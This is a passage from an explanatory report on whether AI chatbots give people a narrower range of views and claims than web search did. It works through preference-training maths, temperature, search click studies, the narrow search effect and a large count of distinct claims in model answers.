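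By contrast, in *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos before and after searching the internet, and their average credibility rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They had already doubted the videos, and there was plenty of reliable coverage of the pandemic. Searching seems to help when good information is easy to find, and to mislead when people can find little besides the false story.

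### Six questions

One answer is usually enough when well-informed people would agree on it and it doesn't depend on the reader's values or circumstances. The table applies this test to six questions.

| Question | Is one answer enough? | What a good answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| How tall is Mount Fuji? | Yes | The figure. Other sources would only repeat it. |
| When do the polls close in my town? | Yes, if it is correct | The time and a link to the election authority. If a popular chatbot gets this wrong, it misleads many voters at once. |
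| Does the measles vaccine cause autism? | Yes, with reasons | A plain "no", where the claim came from, and how researchers tested it. Equal space for both sides would mislead. |
| What caused the First World War? | No | The main explanations that historians defend, and the evidence each relies on. |
| Is nuclear power safe? | In part | The best estimates of accidents and deaths, then the disagreement about how to weigh rare disasters and long-lived waste. |
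| Should voting be compulsory? | No | The arguments on each side, preferably with links to people who hold them. |

It is often hard to tell from a question's wording which kind it is. "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" looks like a request for one fact, but Ukraine didn't bomb it, so a useful reply would correct the premise. "Is nuclear power safe?" looks like a yes-or-no question, but a bare "yes" doesn't show readers that the answer depends on a judgement about risk.

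## Why do language models tend towards one answer?

A newly trained language model can continue the question "is nuclear power safe?" in many ways, some reassuring and some alarming. Developers then adjust the model towards answers that people rate highly, which tends to make a few kinds of answer far more likely than the rest. The chatbot also shows each reader only one of the possible answers, which further reduces the variety they see.

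### The views in the training text

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose 50% of the training passages on nuclear safety call nuclear power safe, 30% say it depends on the regulator, and 20% call it unsafe. The less probability the model gives to the words that actually come next in a passage, the larger the penalty it receives in training. A model that gave all its probability to "safe" would receive an enormous penalty whenever a passage said something else. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the text, so pre-training tends to keep minority views at roughly the share they had.

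That is their share of the text, which may differ from their share among the public or experts. For example, a campaign group that publishes ten pages a week contributes more to the text than a reactor engineer who publishes nothing.

Real models match the proportions in their training text imperfectly. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) compared the output of three families of openly available models, OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, with that text and found the output less varied. Preference training therefore can't be the whole explanation.

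### Each reader sees one draw

The program picks each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. If 1,000 people ask the model described above the nuclear question, about 500 will read that nuclear power is safe, 300 that its safety depends on the regulator, and 200 that it is unsafe.

Developers control how random the picking is with a setting called temperature. The usual rule, which *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives, is to raise each probability to the power 1/t, where t is the temperature, and then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5 the rule squares each probability, and 50%, 30% and 20% become 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5%. At 2 it takes square roots, which gives 41.5%, 32.2% and 26.3%. As the temperature approaches zero, the program always picks the likeliest option, and all 1,000 people read that nuclear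 power is safe. (Real programs apply the rule to one token at a time, not to whole opinions, so these figures are a simplification.)

Low temperatures do have this effect when a model only has to choose an option. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), which tested how well models reproduce people's survey answers, the models' replies to several questions collapsed at low temperatures. Higher temperatures largely solved the problem but risked more invalid replies, so the researchers chose 0.9 as a compromise.

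Turning up the temperature is a crude way to restore variety, because it also raises the probability of continuations that make little sense. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* found that a temperature of about 1.9 made OLMo's output as varied as its training text, but the output then matched the content of that text less well.

### How preference training sharpens the probabilities

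In preference training, people typically compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Developers use these choices to estimate a reward, a number that is higher for answers people would probably prefer, and adjust the model so that its answers earn more reward on average. If reward were the only goal, the best strategy would be to give the answer with the highest reward every time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls this extreme "preference collapse" because it leaves out the preferences of everyone who favoured something else.

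Developers usually avoid the extreme by subtracting a penalty for drifting away from the original model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a popular method of preference training, derives the model that strikes the best balance between the two:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

- The old probability is the chance that the model would have given this answer before preference training.
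- The reward is the answer's score.
- "exp" means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets.
- β (beta) is the weight of the penalty. A large β keeps the model close to the original, and a small one lets the reward dominate.
- ∝ means "proportional to". After working out the right-hand side for every possible answer, divide each result by the total so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

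Suppose β is 0.5 and raters prefer answers that call nuclear power safe, so these answers earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0.

| View | Old probability | Reward | exp(reward / 0.5) | Old probability × exp | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.50 | 1 | 7.39 | 3.69 | 88% |
| Depends on the regulator | 0.30 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 7% |
| Unsafe | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 5% |

Of the 1,000 people who ask, about 880 now read that nuclear power is safe, up from 500.

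The penalty is β multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old. The divergence is the average, weighted by the new probabilities, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. Leaving the model unchanged gives an average reward of 0.5 with no penalty. Always answering "safe" gives a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.35, for a net score of 0.65. The mixture in the table gives an average reward of 0.88 and a penalty of 0.16, for a net score of 0.72, the highest possible.

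*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof of the formula. At the best mixture, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the score, so every answer must have the same value of reward minus β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. In the example, this value is 0.72 for all three answers. Rearranging this condition gives the formula.

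The strength of the effect depends heavily on β. With β at 1, "safe" would rise only to 73%, and with β at 0.25 it would reach 98%. The two unrewarded views keep their ratio of three to two. If all three views earned the same reward, their shares would stay the same. If raters had rewarded "unsafe" instead, its share would have climbed from 20% to 65%. The formula therefore magnifies whatever differences the raters' choices produce, whether or not they favor the majority view.

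Raters might also reward answers that set out all three views. Suppose the original model writes such answers 10% of the time. If they get a reward of 1, all other answers get 0, and β is 0.25, the share of three-view answers rises to 86%. Most people then get much the same answer, but it includes all three views.

### How a majority of raters becomes near-unanimity

Raters often disagree, and preference training can turn a modest majority into something close to a consensus. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and that the original model gives each equally often. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores, a 70–30 split means that A's reward exceeds B's by the logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85. Putting that gap into the formula gives these results:

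| β | How often the new model gives A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% |

With β at 1, the model gives each answer as often as raters preferred it. With β at 0.1, it gives answer B, which 30% of raters preferred, only about once in 4,800 tries. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that the standard methods can amplify majority preferences by several orders of magnitude.

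Raising the temperature hardly helps by then. Even at a temperature of 2, A would appear 98.6% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) reports a similar result for stories generated by several versions of OLMo at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0. Temperature made an appreciable difference only to the version that had gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. That version's self-similarity score fell from 99.2 to 76.9.

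Researchers disagree about which part of the procedure reduces variety. According to *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), developers commonly add the drift penalty to preserve some of the model's variety. Wang and colleagues, who found in 2023 that preference-trained models expressed a limited range of political views, blamed the penalty itself. Both positions make sense, because the penalty preserves more variety than having none would, but it stays small when a model abandons minority answers. It averages over the answers that the new model gives, so an answer that the model has stopped giving adds nothing to it. In the nuclear example, the penalty for dropping two of the three views altogether is only 0.35. If the penalty averaged over the original model's answers instead, dropping any view would make it infinite.

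*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* objects that β controls both how closely the model sticks to what the original model would have written and how varied its answers are. A developer who raises β to keep more views therefore also keeps more of the original model's faults.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximizing average reward. Many training methods have the model generate answers and then reinforce those that score well. If two answers are equally good but one comes up more often, it also gets reinforced more often, which makes it more common still. The formula describes an ideal end point where equally good answers keep their old ratio, but actual training may not reach it. This feedback is one reason collapse can persist even when developers tune the penalty carefully.

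### Raters like familiar text

Raters may also prefer an answer simply because it sounds like text they have read before. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias and link it to long-established findings in psychology that people like what is familiar. They argue that it is a major cause of mode collapse, in which a model keeps producing its most common output. Earlier explanations focused on the training algorithm, but typicality bias is in the data, so a better algorithm would not remove it.

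Adding the bias to the formula shows why it matters. Suppose an answer's reward is its quality plus a bonus for familiarity, equal to α (alpha) times the logarithm of its old probability. The new probability is then proportional to the old probability raised to the power 1 + α/β, multiplied by exp(quality/β). If all the answers are equally good, only the first factor changes their relative probabilities. With α equal to β, the power is 2, and the nuclear views go from 50%, 30% and 20% to 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5%, the same figures as at a temperature of 0.5. Raters who have no opinion about nuclear power but slightly prefer familiar text would therefore have the same effect as a developer who permanently lowered the temperature.

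Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using existing sets of human ratings. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters choosing between two answers tended to favour the one to which a base model, one that has had only pre-training, assigned a higher probability, even when both were equally correct. Collecting more ratings of the same kind therefore wouldn't remove the bias, because even a perfect estimate of what raters prefer would contain it.

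This is good evidence that raters' choices correlate with familiarity, but weaker evidence that familiarity causes them. More probable text may also be clearer or better organised, even among answers matched for correctness. Familiar wording also doesn't always express familiar opinions. For example, a base model could assign a higher probability to an argument against nuclear power in plain, conventional prose than to an eccentric argument in its favour. Typicality bias therefore explains very well why a chatbot keeps telling the same joke, but it is less certain how much it narrows the range of political or scientific views.

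### Measuring the loss of variety

*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024) gave an early name to the tendency of a model's output to be less varied than its source data. The study compared book reviews written by models that are now old with reviews written by people. The models' reviews were overwhelmingly positive and covered a narrower range of opinion than the human ones. Preference training reduced variety more than the other factors examined, and the simple remedies tried did not work well.

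Wu and colleagues found the same narrowing in computer code, but the models' programs were more accurate than the source material. Less variety is a benefit when most of what is lost is wrong. They also warned that a model that reproduced the full range of its source text would reproduce the toxic parts too. They couldn't analyse the models' full training data, which weakens their comparison.

A newer test suggests that it was easier to make models less positive than to make their answers more varied. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared 300 generated reviews of ten books with 300 by people. The generated reviews were still more alike than the human ones, but Google's Gemini 2.5 gave the books lower ratings on average than people did.

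Book reviews show how a model's answers vary, but not whether the model can stand in for a population of different people. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) studied this in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* by having models simulate groups of individuals. When a hundred people answer the same question, their answers differ partly because each person wavers and partly because people think differently. A model could imitate the first kind of variation with random noise while every simulated person held the same concepts. Murthy and colleagues therefore compared the variation within each simulated individual with the variation across the group, in two areas where researchers already had rich data on people.

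Models that had gone through alignment, here meaning training on preferences from people or from another AI, generally showed less diversity than versions with only instruction fine-tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. This suggests that preference training is one cause. But no model was as diverse as people, even without preference training, which fits the evidence that narrowing starts earlier.

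*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measured how widely base and aligned versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 spread their probability over possible next steps as they write. Its measure, the branching factor, is roughly the number of equally likely next steps that would give the same uncertainty as the model's actual, uneven probabilities. For a single choice among our three views, the branching factor would be 2.8 before preference training and 1.6 after it. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a thesis that includes this work, describes how aligned models concentrate their probability sharply near the start of an answer, where base models still have many options. If an answer's opening words commit it to a position, as "Yes, nuclear power is safe" does, most of the variety is gone by the end of the first sentence.

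None of this makes narrowing inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models produced more varied output than the human text they were meant to match. Supervised fine-tuning on suitable examples could bring variety closer to the target, whether a model started with too little or too much.

### Is a chatbot a blurry copy of the web?

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang gives a popular explanation of why chatbots lose detail in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), an essay for *The New Yorker*. The essay begins with a German construction company that photocopied the floor plan of a house in 2013. The plan listed the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy showed 14.13 for all three. To save memory, the photocopier had stored one image for several patches that looked alike and printed it in each place.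 The copy was sharp, so nothing about it suggested an error.

Chiang compares ChatGPT to a JPEG, an image file that saves space by throwing away detail. In a passage reproduced in Pixel Envy's *Large Language Models Are Blurry JPEGs of the Web*, he says that the chatbot keeps much of the web's information but not the exact words, and that its fluent grammar hides the loss. The comparison explains why a chatbot working from its training alone can give the gist of a famous report but often can't quote it accurately. It also explains why rare facts are the most likely to be lost, since a model with limited capacity gains more from learning a pattern that occurs a million times than a detail that occurs once. The three rooms also illustrate what critics fear, because several different values were turned into one.

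But compression need not lose anything. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) explains that predicting text with probabilities is essentially equivalent to lossless compression, which allows exact recovery of the original. Less likely text gets a longer code, whose length in bits is about −log₂ of the text's probability (*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, 2026). In our example, the "unsafe" view starts at 20%, so its code is about 2.3 bits long. After preference training the code is 4.4 bits long, but anyone with the model and the code can still recover the view. Chiang's point still holds in part, because a chatbot's users have only the model and their own question, not the code. A more specific question supplies some of the information that the code would.

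The JPEG comparison is more seriously misleading about where the narrowing comes from, because it suggests that a bigger model would give a more faithful picture of the web, as a larger file gives a sharper image. In the nuclear example, the original model had already copied the proportions perfectly, and preference training then changed them on purpose to suit the raters. A JPEG also shows the same picture each time, whereas a chatbot writes a new text for every reader, so readers can get different views from the same model. The comparison also doesn't fit retrieval, where the model can quote web pages directly.

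### Asking for the other answers

Readers can often still get the unlikely views by asking for them. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a request for a joke about coffee. An aligned model asked for one joke tends to give the same one each time, because the most typical joke is the most likely reply. When the prompt asks for five jokes with their probabilities, the most likely reply is a list, so the model produces different jokes.

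*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measured how many valid answers language models can list for simple questions that have many. A single answer covered about 6% of the possibilities, since it could name only one. When the prompt asked for a full list, the first ten answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o covered 48% and the first 50 covered 90%. A much smaller Llama model did almost as well. Both models could evidently list far more answers than a single reply included, so they gave a narrow reply partly by default.

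Defaults still matter, because many people will type a short question and read whatever comes back. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), one-sided training after pre-training changed the view that models gave by default. Some of the models could still argue the other side when prompted, but further training eroded that ability too.

Asking for different answers also works less well for some kinds of material. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* found that new stories stayed similar even when the prompt told the model to avoid its earlier ones. On obscure subjects, a model may be unable to retrieve all the competing accounts. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on 1,094 questions about little-known subjects on which accounts differ. One recent model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, achieved complete recall on only 16% of them, and setting the temperature to 0 or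 1 made no significant difference to that figure.

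## How varied were the search results that people actually read?

A chatbot's single default answer reduces the variety of information people see only if they used to find more variety elsewhere. A search results page may list ten sources, but a reader may open only one or none. A fair comparison therefore has to measure both the variety on the page and the variety in what people read.

### Early worries about search engines

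Critics accused search engines of narrowing the web more than twenty years before ChatGPT. Introna and Nissenbaum (2000) argued in *Shaping the web* that search engines systematically make some sites prominent at the expense of others, sometimes by design and sometimes accidentally. They doubted that market competition would correct this.

Part of the problem was that search engines left out most pages. The Wilson Quarterly's *Searching Web Equality*, a summary of the article, puts the web then at about 800 million pages. A 1999 study found that no leading search engine indexed more than 16% of them, and all the engines together covered only 42%. Sites with many links from other sites were more likely to be indexed and to rank well, so Introna and Nissenbaum expected "popular, wealthy, and powerful sites" to overwhelm the rest. They wanted search companies to publish their ranking rules.

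Laura Granka, a Stanford researcher who also worked for Google, disagreed about the remedy. In *The Politics of Search*, Granka (2010) argued that full disclosure would help spammers, and that rival engines would all return the same sites if they copied one another's rules.

Google and its main rival, Bing, returned quite different sites. Yagci, Sünkler and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparison of Source Distribution and Result Overlap in Web Search Engines*, collected the top ten results for 3,537 trending German and American searches. Google's and Bing's sites overlapped by 28% for the German searches and 25% for the American ones. Two lists of ten different sites overlap by 25% when they share four. Two smaller engines that draw partly on Bing's index, DuckDuckGo and Metager, overlapped with Bing by 63% to 70%, so moving from Bing to either of them added much less variety.

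A few sites dominated the results of every search engine. Wikipedia alone supplied about a tenth of Google's American results. But most of the searches were about news, celebrities and sport, so the study provides little evidence about disputed questions.

### The few outlets in Google's news box

Google places a box of news articles called Top Stories on some results pages, often near the top. In *Search as News Curator*, Trielli and Diakopoulos (2019) tracked this box for a month in late 2017. Their program ran searches on 188 news topics, repeating each search every minute for 24 hours, and recorded the three articles shown.

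Of the 678 outlets that appeared, 20 took 52.1% of the places. CNN, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* together took 23.0%. The average search term brought up 19 outlets over its tracking period, but anyone who looked once saw three articles at most. Results for some terms were much more concentrated than the number of outlets suggests. For "rex tillerson", the American secretary of state at the time, 38 outlets appeared, but two filled 75.2% of the places.

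Different outlets may still say the same thing. As a rough guide to viewpoints, Trielli and Diakopoulos used ratings based on the politics of the Facebook users who shared each outlet's stories. Left-leaning outlets filled 62.4% of the places, right-leaning ones filled 11.3%, and the rest were unrated. Much of this imbalance already existed in the supply of news. A large database of online articles on the same topics had 2.2 left-leaning articles for every right-leaning one, compared with 3.2 in Google's box.

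Different people also got much the same outlets. In *Google News and machine gatekeepers*, 86 people used their own accounts to search Google News for two party leaders and two contested political topics. Nine outlets supplied 75% of the 775 recommendations they reported. The results varied with location, but the researchers found no link to people's politics or their earlier news searches. That is reassuring about personalised "filter bubbles", but it also means that people were already getting a shared and fairly short list of news sources from search.

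### How far down the page people went

*Google the Gatekeeper* (Gleason, Hu and colleagues, 2023) used a browser extension to record what 1,756 volunteers did on 477,485 Google results pages in 2020. The researchers left out searches for a particular website and searches that people immediately reworded. On the remaining pages, people clicked a link 52.5% of the time, and 30% of those clicks went to the top result. *Market or Markets?* (2024), which also used browser records from 2020, reported a lower click rate of 38.2% before similar exclusions. Both studies could detect only the first click on a page, so they don't show how often people came back to open a second result.

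Estimates of how often people click each result vary widely with the searches and websites sampled. Search Engine Journal's *Over 25% of People Click the First Google Search Result* reports industry figures of 28.5% for the first result and 11% for the third. *Device-dependent click-through rate estimation in Google organic search results* (Strzelecki and Miklosik, 2024) reports 9.28% and 3.11%. In both sets, the first result gets between two and a half and three times as many clicks as the third.

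The top result may attract more clicks because it is better, or because it is at the top. The second effect is called position bias, and researchers can isolate it by shuffling the list. Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues (2018) shuffled lists of related articles in Sowiport, a digital library, for *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems*. People clicked the top recommendation 0.189% of the time, compared with the 0.123% expected if position made no difference.

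In the experiments in *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023), the odds that people clicked on an accurate result fell by about 16% with each step down the page. At that rate, the odds for the tenth result are about a fifth of those for the first. People rated accurate results as equally trustworthy wherever they appeared, so they seem to have skipped the lower ones because of their position.

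### Featured snippets as single answers

Google was already giving some searchers a single answer through featured snippets, each quoted from one website. Gleason and colleagues estimated the snippets' effect by matching very similar searches that did and didn't produce one. A snippet lowered the share of results pages that got a click by 6.5 percentage points and kept people on the results page 3.7 seconds longer. Direct answers, such as dictionary definitions and sports scores, lowered that share by 12.1 points and added 10.9 seconds.

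This pattern is consistent with people reading the answer on the results page and leaving satisfied, which is a good outcome if the answer is right. But some snippets mislead. Gleason and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which 70% of the results with misleading information about members of Congress appeared in featured snippets, although that figure doesn't show what share of all snippets were wrong. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025) cites research in which inaccurate snippets significantly affected what people found credible.

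### What people chose from political results

Readers can also narrow what they read by choosing sources they like. In *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, Robertson and colleagues compared the news sites that Google showed people around the 2018 and 2020 American elections with the sites those people then visited. The final version appeared in *Nature* in 2023. According to Northeastern University, where some of the researchers worked, the study covered 102,114 search results from 275 people in 2018 and 226,035 from 418 people in 2020.

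A person's politics had only a "small and inconsistent relationship" with how much partisan or unreliable news appeared in their results, but predicted more consistently which links they followed. Strong Republicans and strong Democrats saw similar amounts of such news, but strong Republicans visited more of it. Nature Asia reports that unreliable news was rarer in the results than among the links people followed from them or in their wider browsing.

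These averages include a small group who read much more unreliable news than the rest. Tech Policy Press' *Strong Republicans Asymmetrically Select into Echo Chambers When Searching Google, Researchers Conclude* notes that less than a quarter of participants accounted for most of the exposure to it. For someone in that group, an AI answer that drew evenly on Google's results could offer a broader range of information than the pages they would have chosen.

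Robertson and colleagues scored whole websites, so they couldn't tell whether two readers of the same site saw articles with opposing views. Readers can easily see opposing articles if they word their searches differently.

### The narrow search effect

People tend to word a search in line with what they already believe, and the search engine finds pages that match the wording. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) tested this in 21 studies with 9,906 participants in all.

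Researchers first asked 768 people for their beliefs on six topics and for the search they would use to learn more about each. An assistant who didn't know the hypothesis rated the direction of each search. The share of searches that leaned one way ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic effects of coronavirus. The direction of the searches correlated weakly with people's beliefs, at between 0.13 and 0.24. The correlation was 0.34 when another 713 people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% said they had worded the search to confirm what they believed.

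Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 1,658 people one of two opposite searches, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, people's beliefs differed in the direction of their search on all six topics. The gap was 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates and 1.39 for nuclear energy. The wording alone had no such effect in a follow-up test, where 251 people thought they were seeing results for different caffeine searches but all saw the same page.

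The effect extended to behaviour. Among 346 students in the Netherlands, 52% of those who had searched for caffeine's benefits chose a caffeinated energy drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who had searched for its risks.

Leung and Urminsky then showed 774 people ChatGPT's answers to the same kinds of slanted query. ChatGPT was running GPT-3.5, which is now an old model. The gap for petrol prices was 0.53 standard deviations, almost the same as with Google. The gap for crime rates was also 0.53, which was larger than Google's, and the gap for nuclear energy was 0.50, which was much smaller than Google's. The comparisons with Google are rough because different people took part in each study.

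ChatGPT's answers did mention the opposing view. In Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026), Urminsky describes a typical answer as a few detailed paragraphs on the side the user asked about, followed by a short caveat. He concludes that the caveat is not enough, because readers respond to the weight of evidence on each side. An answer can therefore include both views and still push people towards one.

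The researchers also tried several ways of weakening the effect. Beliefs in the table are averages on a seven-point scale, where higher numbers mean more positive views.

| What they changed | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Asked people to search for caffeine a second time | 130 | No improvement over one search |
| Asked people, before they searched, how the opposite search might have changed their beliefs | 431 | The gap between "benefits" and "risks" searchers was 0.87 points, against 1.67 when the question came afterwards |
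| Mixed results for "caffeine health risks and benefits" into people's own results | 193 | Average belief of 4.72, against 4.22 with their own results alone |
| Showed balanced results on how age affects thinking | 770 | 3.88, against 3.28 |
| Told a chatbot to give a balanced answer on the same subject | 793 | 3.98, against 3.40 |

People rated the broader results and answers as no less useful or relevant than the narrow ones. Microsoft's Bing sometimes made a similar change when it first added AI to search. Urminsky says Bing turned some slanted questions into balanced ones, and that the narrow search effect disappeared on those topics.

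The wording of searches explains only a small part of why people keep their opinions. In a study of 751 people, the coefficient linking beliefs before and after a search was 0.64 when people used their own wording and 0.55 when everyone used the same balanced search. The studies measured whether beliefs changed, not whether they became more accurate. In Biz New Orleans' *Tulane Study Reveals Online Searches Reinforce Bias*, Leung says the team still needs to learn when broader results would expose people to more inaccurate content. Urminsky expects people to have different motives when they search on heated political issues.

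### What a typical reader stood to lose

Suppose 1,000 people search for "is nuclear power safe?" and behave like the average volunteer in Gleason's data. About 525 open a page. Roughly 160 choose the top result, and about 365 choose something else. Each person reads very little, so if they got one decent AI answer instead, most would lose only a glance at some titles and the option of clicking further. As a group, though, they read a range of pages, and that range would shrink if all 1,000 read the same answer.

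How much variety people lose when a chatbot's answer replaces a list of links depends on the kind of search. People looking up a quick fact lose almost nothing, since the other links mostly repeat the answer and Google often displayed it above them anyway.

The results of health searches depend heavily on wording. Urminsky found that neutral questions about caffeine's health effects brought up a mixture of pages, while a search for its benefits brought up mostly benefits. A one-sided chatbot answer could therefore narrow what people see when they ask neutrally, but those who search only for benefits already see little variety and would gain from an answer that gave the risks equal weight.

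A few large publishers already filled much of the news results, so people who switch from search to chatbots for political news stand to lose their choice of source more than a wide range of outlets. Strong partisans often used that choice to read what suited them, but other readers could use it to compare how rival outlets covered a story.

Researchers have the most to lose from stopping at a chatbot's summary. A scientist who would have read fifteen papers on waste storage misses far more than someone who would have opened one news article. Position bias affects academic searches too, but some researchers go a long way down the list. *Overview of LiLAS 2021* (2022) found that users of LIVIVO, an academic search engine that shows ten results per page, rarely clicked anything beyond the fifth page, which still left 50 results within reach. *Users and Contemporary SERPs* (2022) found that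 people tended to open more results on complex tasks than on simple ones, although the differences were not statistically significant.

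## Do chatbot answers contain fewer distinct claims than search results?

Chatbot answers contain fewer distinct claims than web pages when researchers pool many of each on the same topic. But a single AI answer covers about as many themes as the titles and snippets on one page of search results, and that comparison is closer to the choice most readers face.

A claim here means one statement, such as "coal causes more deaths per unit of electricity than nuclear power". Claim diversity depends on how many distinct claims appear about a topic and on whether a few of them dominate. Researchers can't measure it by comparing wording, because answers can make the same claim in different words, and almost identical sentences can contradict each other.

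### Counting claims in 1.7 million answers

Dustin Wright, a computer scientist now at Aalborg University, led the most detailed count, which University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) summarises. Wright and colleagues tested 27 language models on 155 topics. Some were general, such as nuclear weapons, marriage and democracy. The others were people and events from 12 countries, such as the Falklands War and K-pop. The count had four steps:

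1. **Generate.** Each model answered 200 differently worded prompts on every topic, based on questions from real users. It did this once from its training alone and once with retrieval, which produced about 1.7 million answers in all.
2. **Split.** A language model broke the answers into short statements that make sense on their own. This gave 70 million claims.
3. **Cluster.** For each claim, a program found the six most similar earlier ones. A second program then checked whether the new claim implied any of them and they implied it. If so, the claim joined the group of its best match, and otherwise it started a new group.
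4. **Score.** The researchers calculated how many groups there were and how evenly the claims were divided among them.

The two-way check in the third step matters because a program that measures only similarity can group opposite claims together. Wright and colleagues give the example of "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" added. A standard program scored the pair at 0.94, on a scale where 1 means identical.

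The clustering still made mistakes. In an automated check, about 14% of the claims left outside a group belonged in it. Such mistakes make both web pages and chatbot answers look more varied than they are.

### The effective number of claims

A simple count of groups would treat a claim that appears once in a million answers the same as one that appears in every answer. Wright and colleagues used the effective number instead, which is the number of equally common claims that would give the same variety as the uneven set they observed:

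effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is a claim's share of all the claims made, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ adds up the results for every distinct claim. The term "exp" raises e to the power in brackets.

Suppose a chatbot's answers about nuclear power contain four distinct claims. If each makes up 25% of the total, the effective number is exactly 4. If one makes up 70% and the others 10% each, the calculation goes as follows:

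- The common claim contributes 0.7 × 0.357 = 0.250.
- Each rare claim contributes 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.230, so the three together contribute 0.691.
- The total is 0.940 after rounding, and e to the power 0.940 is about 2.6.

All four claims still appear, but most answers make the same one, so the score falls.

Larger collections also contain more claims, so to compare them fairly, the researchers trimmed the collections to a similar level of completeness before scoring them. They didn't trim search collections that were already less complete than the rest, so the scores for search may be too low.

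### Search came out ahead of every model

For the search baseline, Wright and colleagues typed the name of each topic into Google and collected up to 40 pages. These pages had an average effective number of 3,110 claims. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 2,621. Search was therefore at least 18.7% more varied than the best model. (The press release describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied than Google, but 2,621 is 15.7% below 3,110.)

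The gap was much larger for most models. A statistical analysis that allowed for differences between models gave these averages:

| Source of the claims | Effective number |
|---|---|
| Models working from their training alone | 940 |
| The same models with retrieval | 1,596 |
| Google results | 3,111 |

The figure for search is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for its lead over models working alone runs from about 990 to 3,350.

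However, models' answers became more varied over three years of releases, with scores rising in every model family except Alibaba's Qwen. The effective number for GPT-5, released in August 2025, was more than five times that for GPT-4o, OpenAI's model from a year earlier. This counts against the idea that chatbots inevitably become narrower with each generation, and against using results from 2023 to judge current products. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5, so the gap with search may have changed again.

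Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones. Medium-sized models averaged 910, while small models scored about 219 higher and large ones about 186 lower. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more of their training text and so repeat the same standard facts. Another possibility is that small models score higher because they make more mistakes. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of GPT-5, the most varied model, so it is unclear whether the pattern extends to it.

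Retrieval helped some topics more than others, with the United States, India, Russia, France and China among the countries that gained most. Countries whose topics returned more varied search results tended to gain more, with a correlation of 0.73. The researchers ran their searches from the United States, which may have given them fewer good pages about other places.

They also compared the models' unaided answers with Wikipedia in English and in local languages, for eight countries. For five countries, the answers reflected a significantly wider range of claims from the English edition than from the local one. The reverse was not true for any country. So someone who asks in English about a Korean uprising will probably get English-language writers' version of it. The prompts were all in English, so the result doesn't show what a person asking in Korean would read.

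### Nobody reads 200 answers or 40 pages

In the press release, Wright says that people are "exposed to the same information over and over again", but the study measured what models wrote, and no individual reader would see all of it. The 40 pages on a topic averaged 12,836 tokens each and totaled more than 380,000 words. The 200 answers could run to 420,000 tokens, or about 315,000 words. A real reader would see one answer, or a page of results and perhaps one article.

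The comparison is more informative about a whole population, whose members ask in different ways and open different pages. Even then, the score gives a claim on the fortieth page the same weight as one on the first, although the top result gets far more clicks than those below it. Weighting each page by its number of readers would probably lower the score for search, but we don't know by how much.

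In another respect, the baseline understates the variety of the web, because the researchers used only one search per topic but gave the models 200 wordings. People who searched for "is democracy failing?" and "history of democracy" would find different pages. Models with retrieval drew on 20 pages per topic, half as many as the search baseline, and each prompt included at most 1,000 tokens from those pages. These limits may explain part of the remaining gap between those models and search.

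The effective number also doesn't account for whether a claim is true. A model that gives three different birthdays for a politician scores higher than one that gives the right date every time. Web pages contain errors too, so we can't tell how much of either score represents useful knowledge without checking the claims.

### What ChatGPT's users would have found on Google

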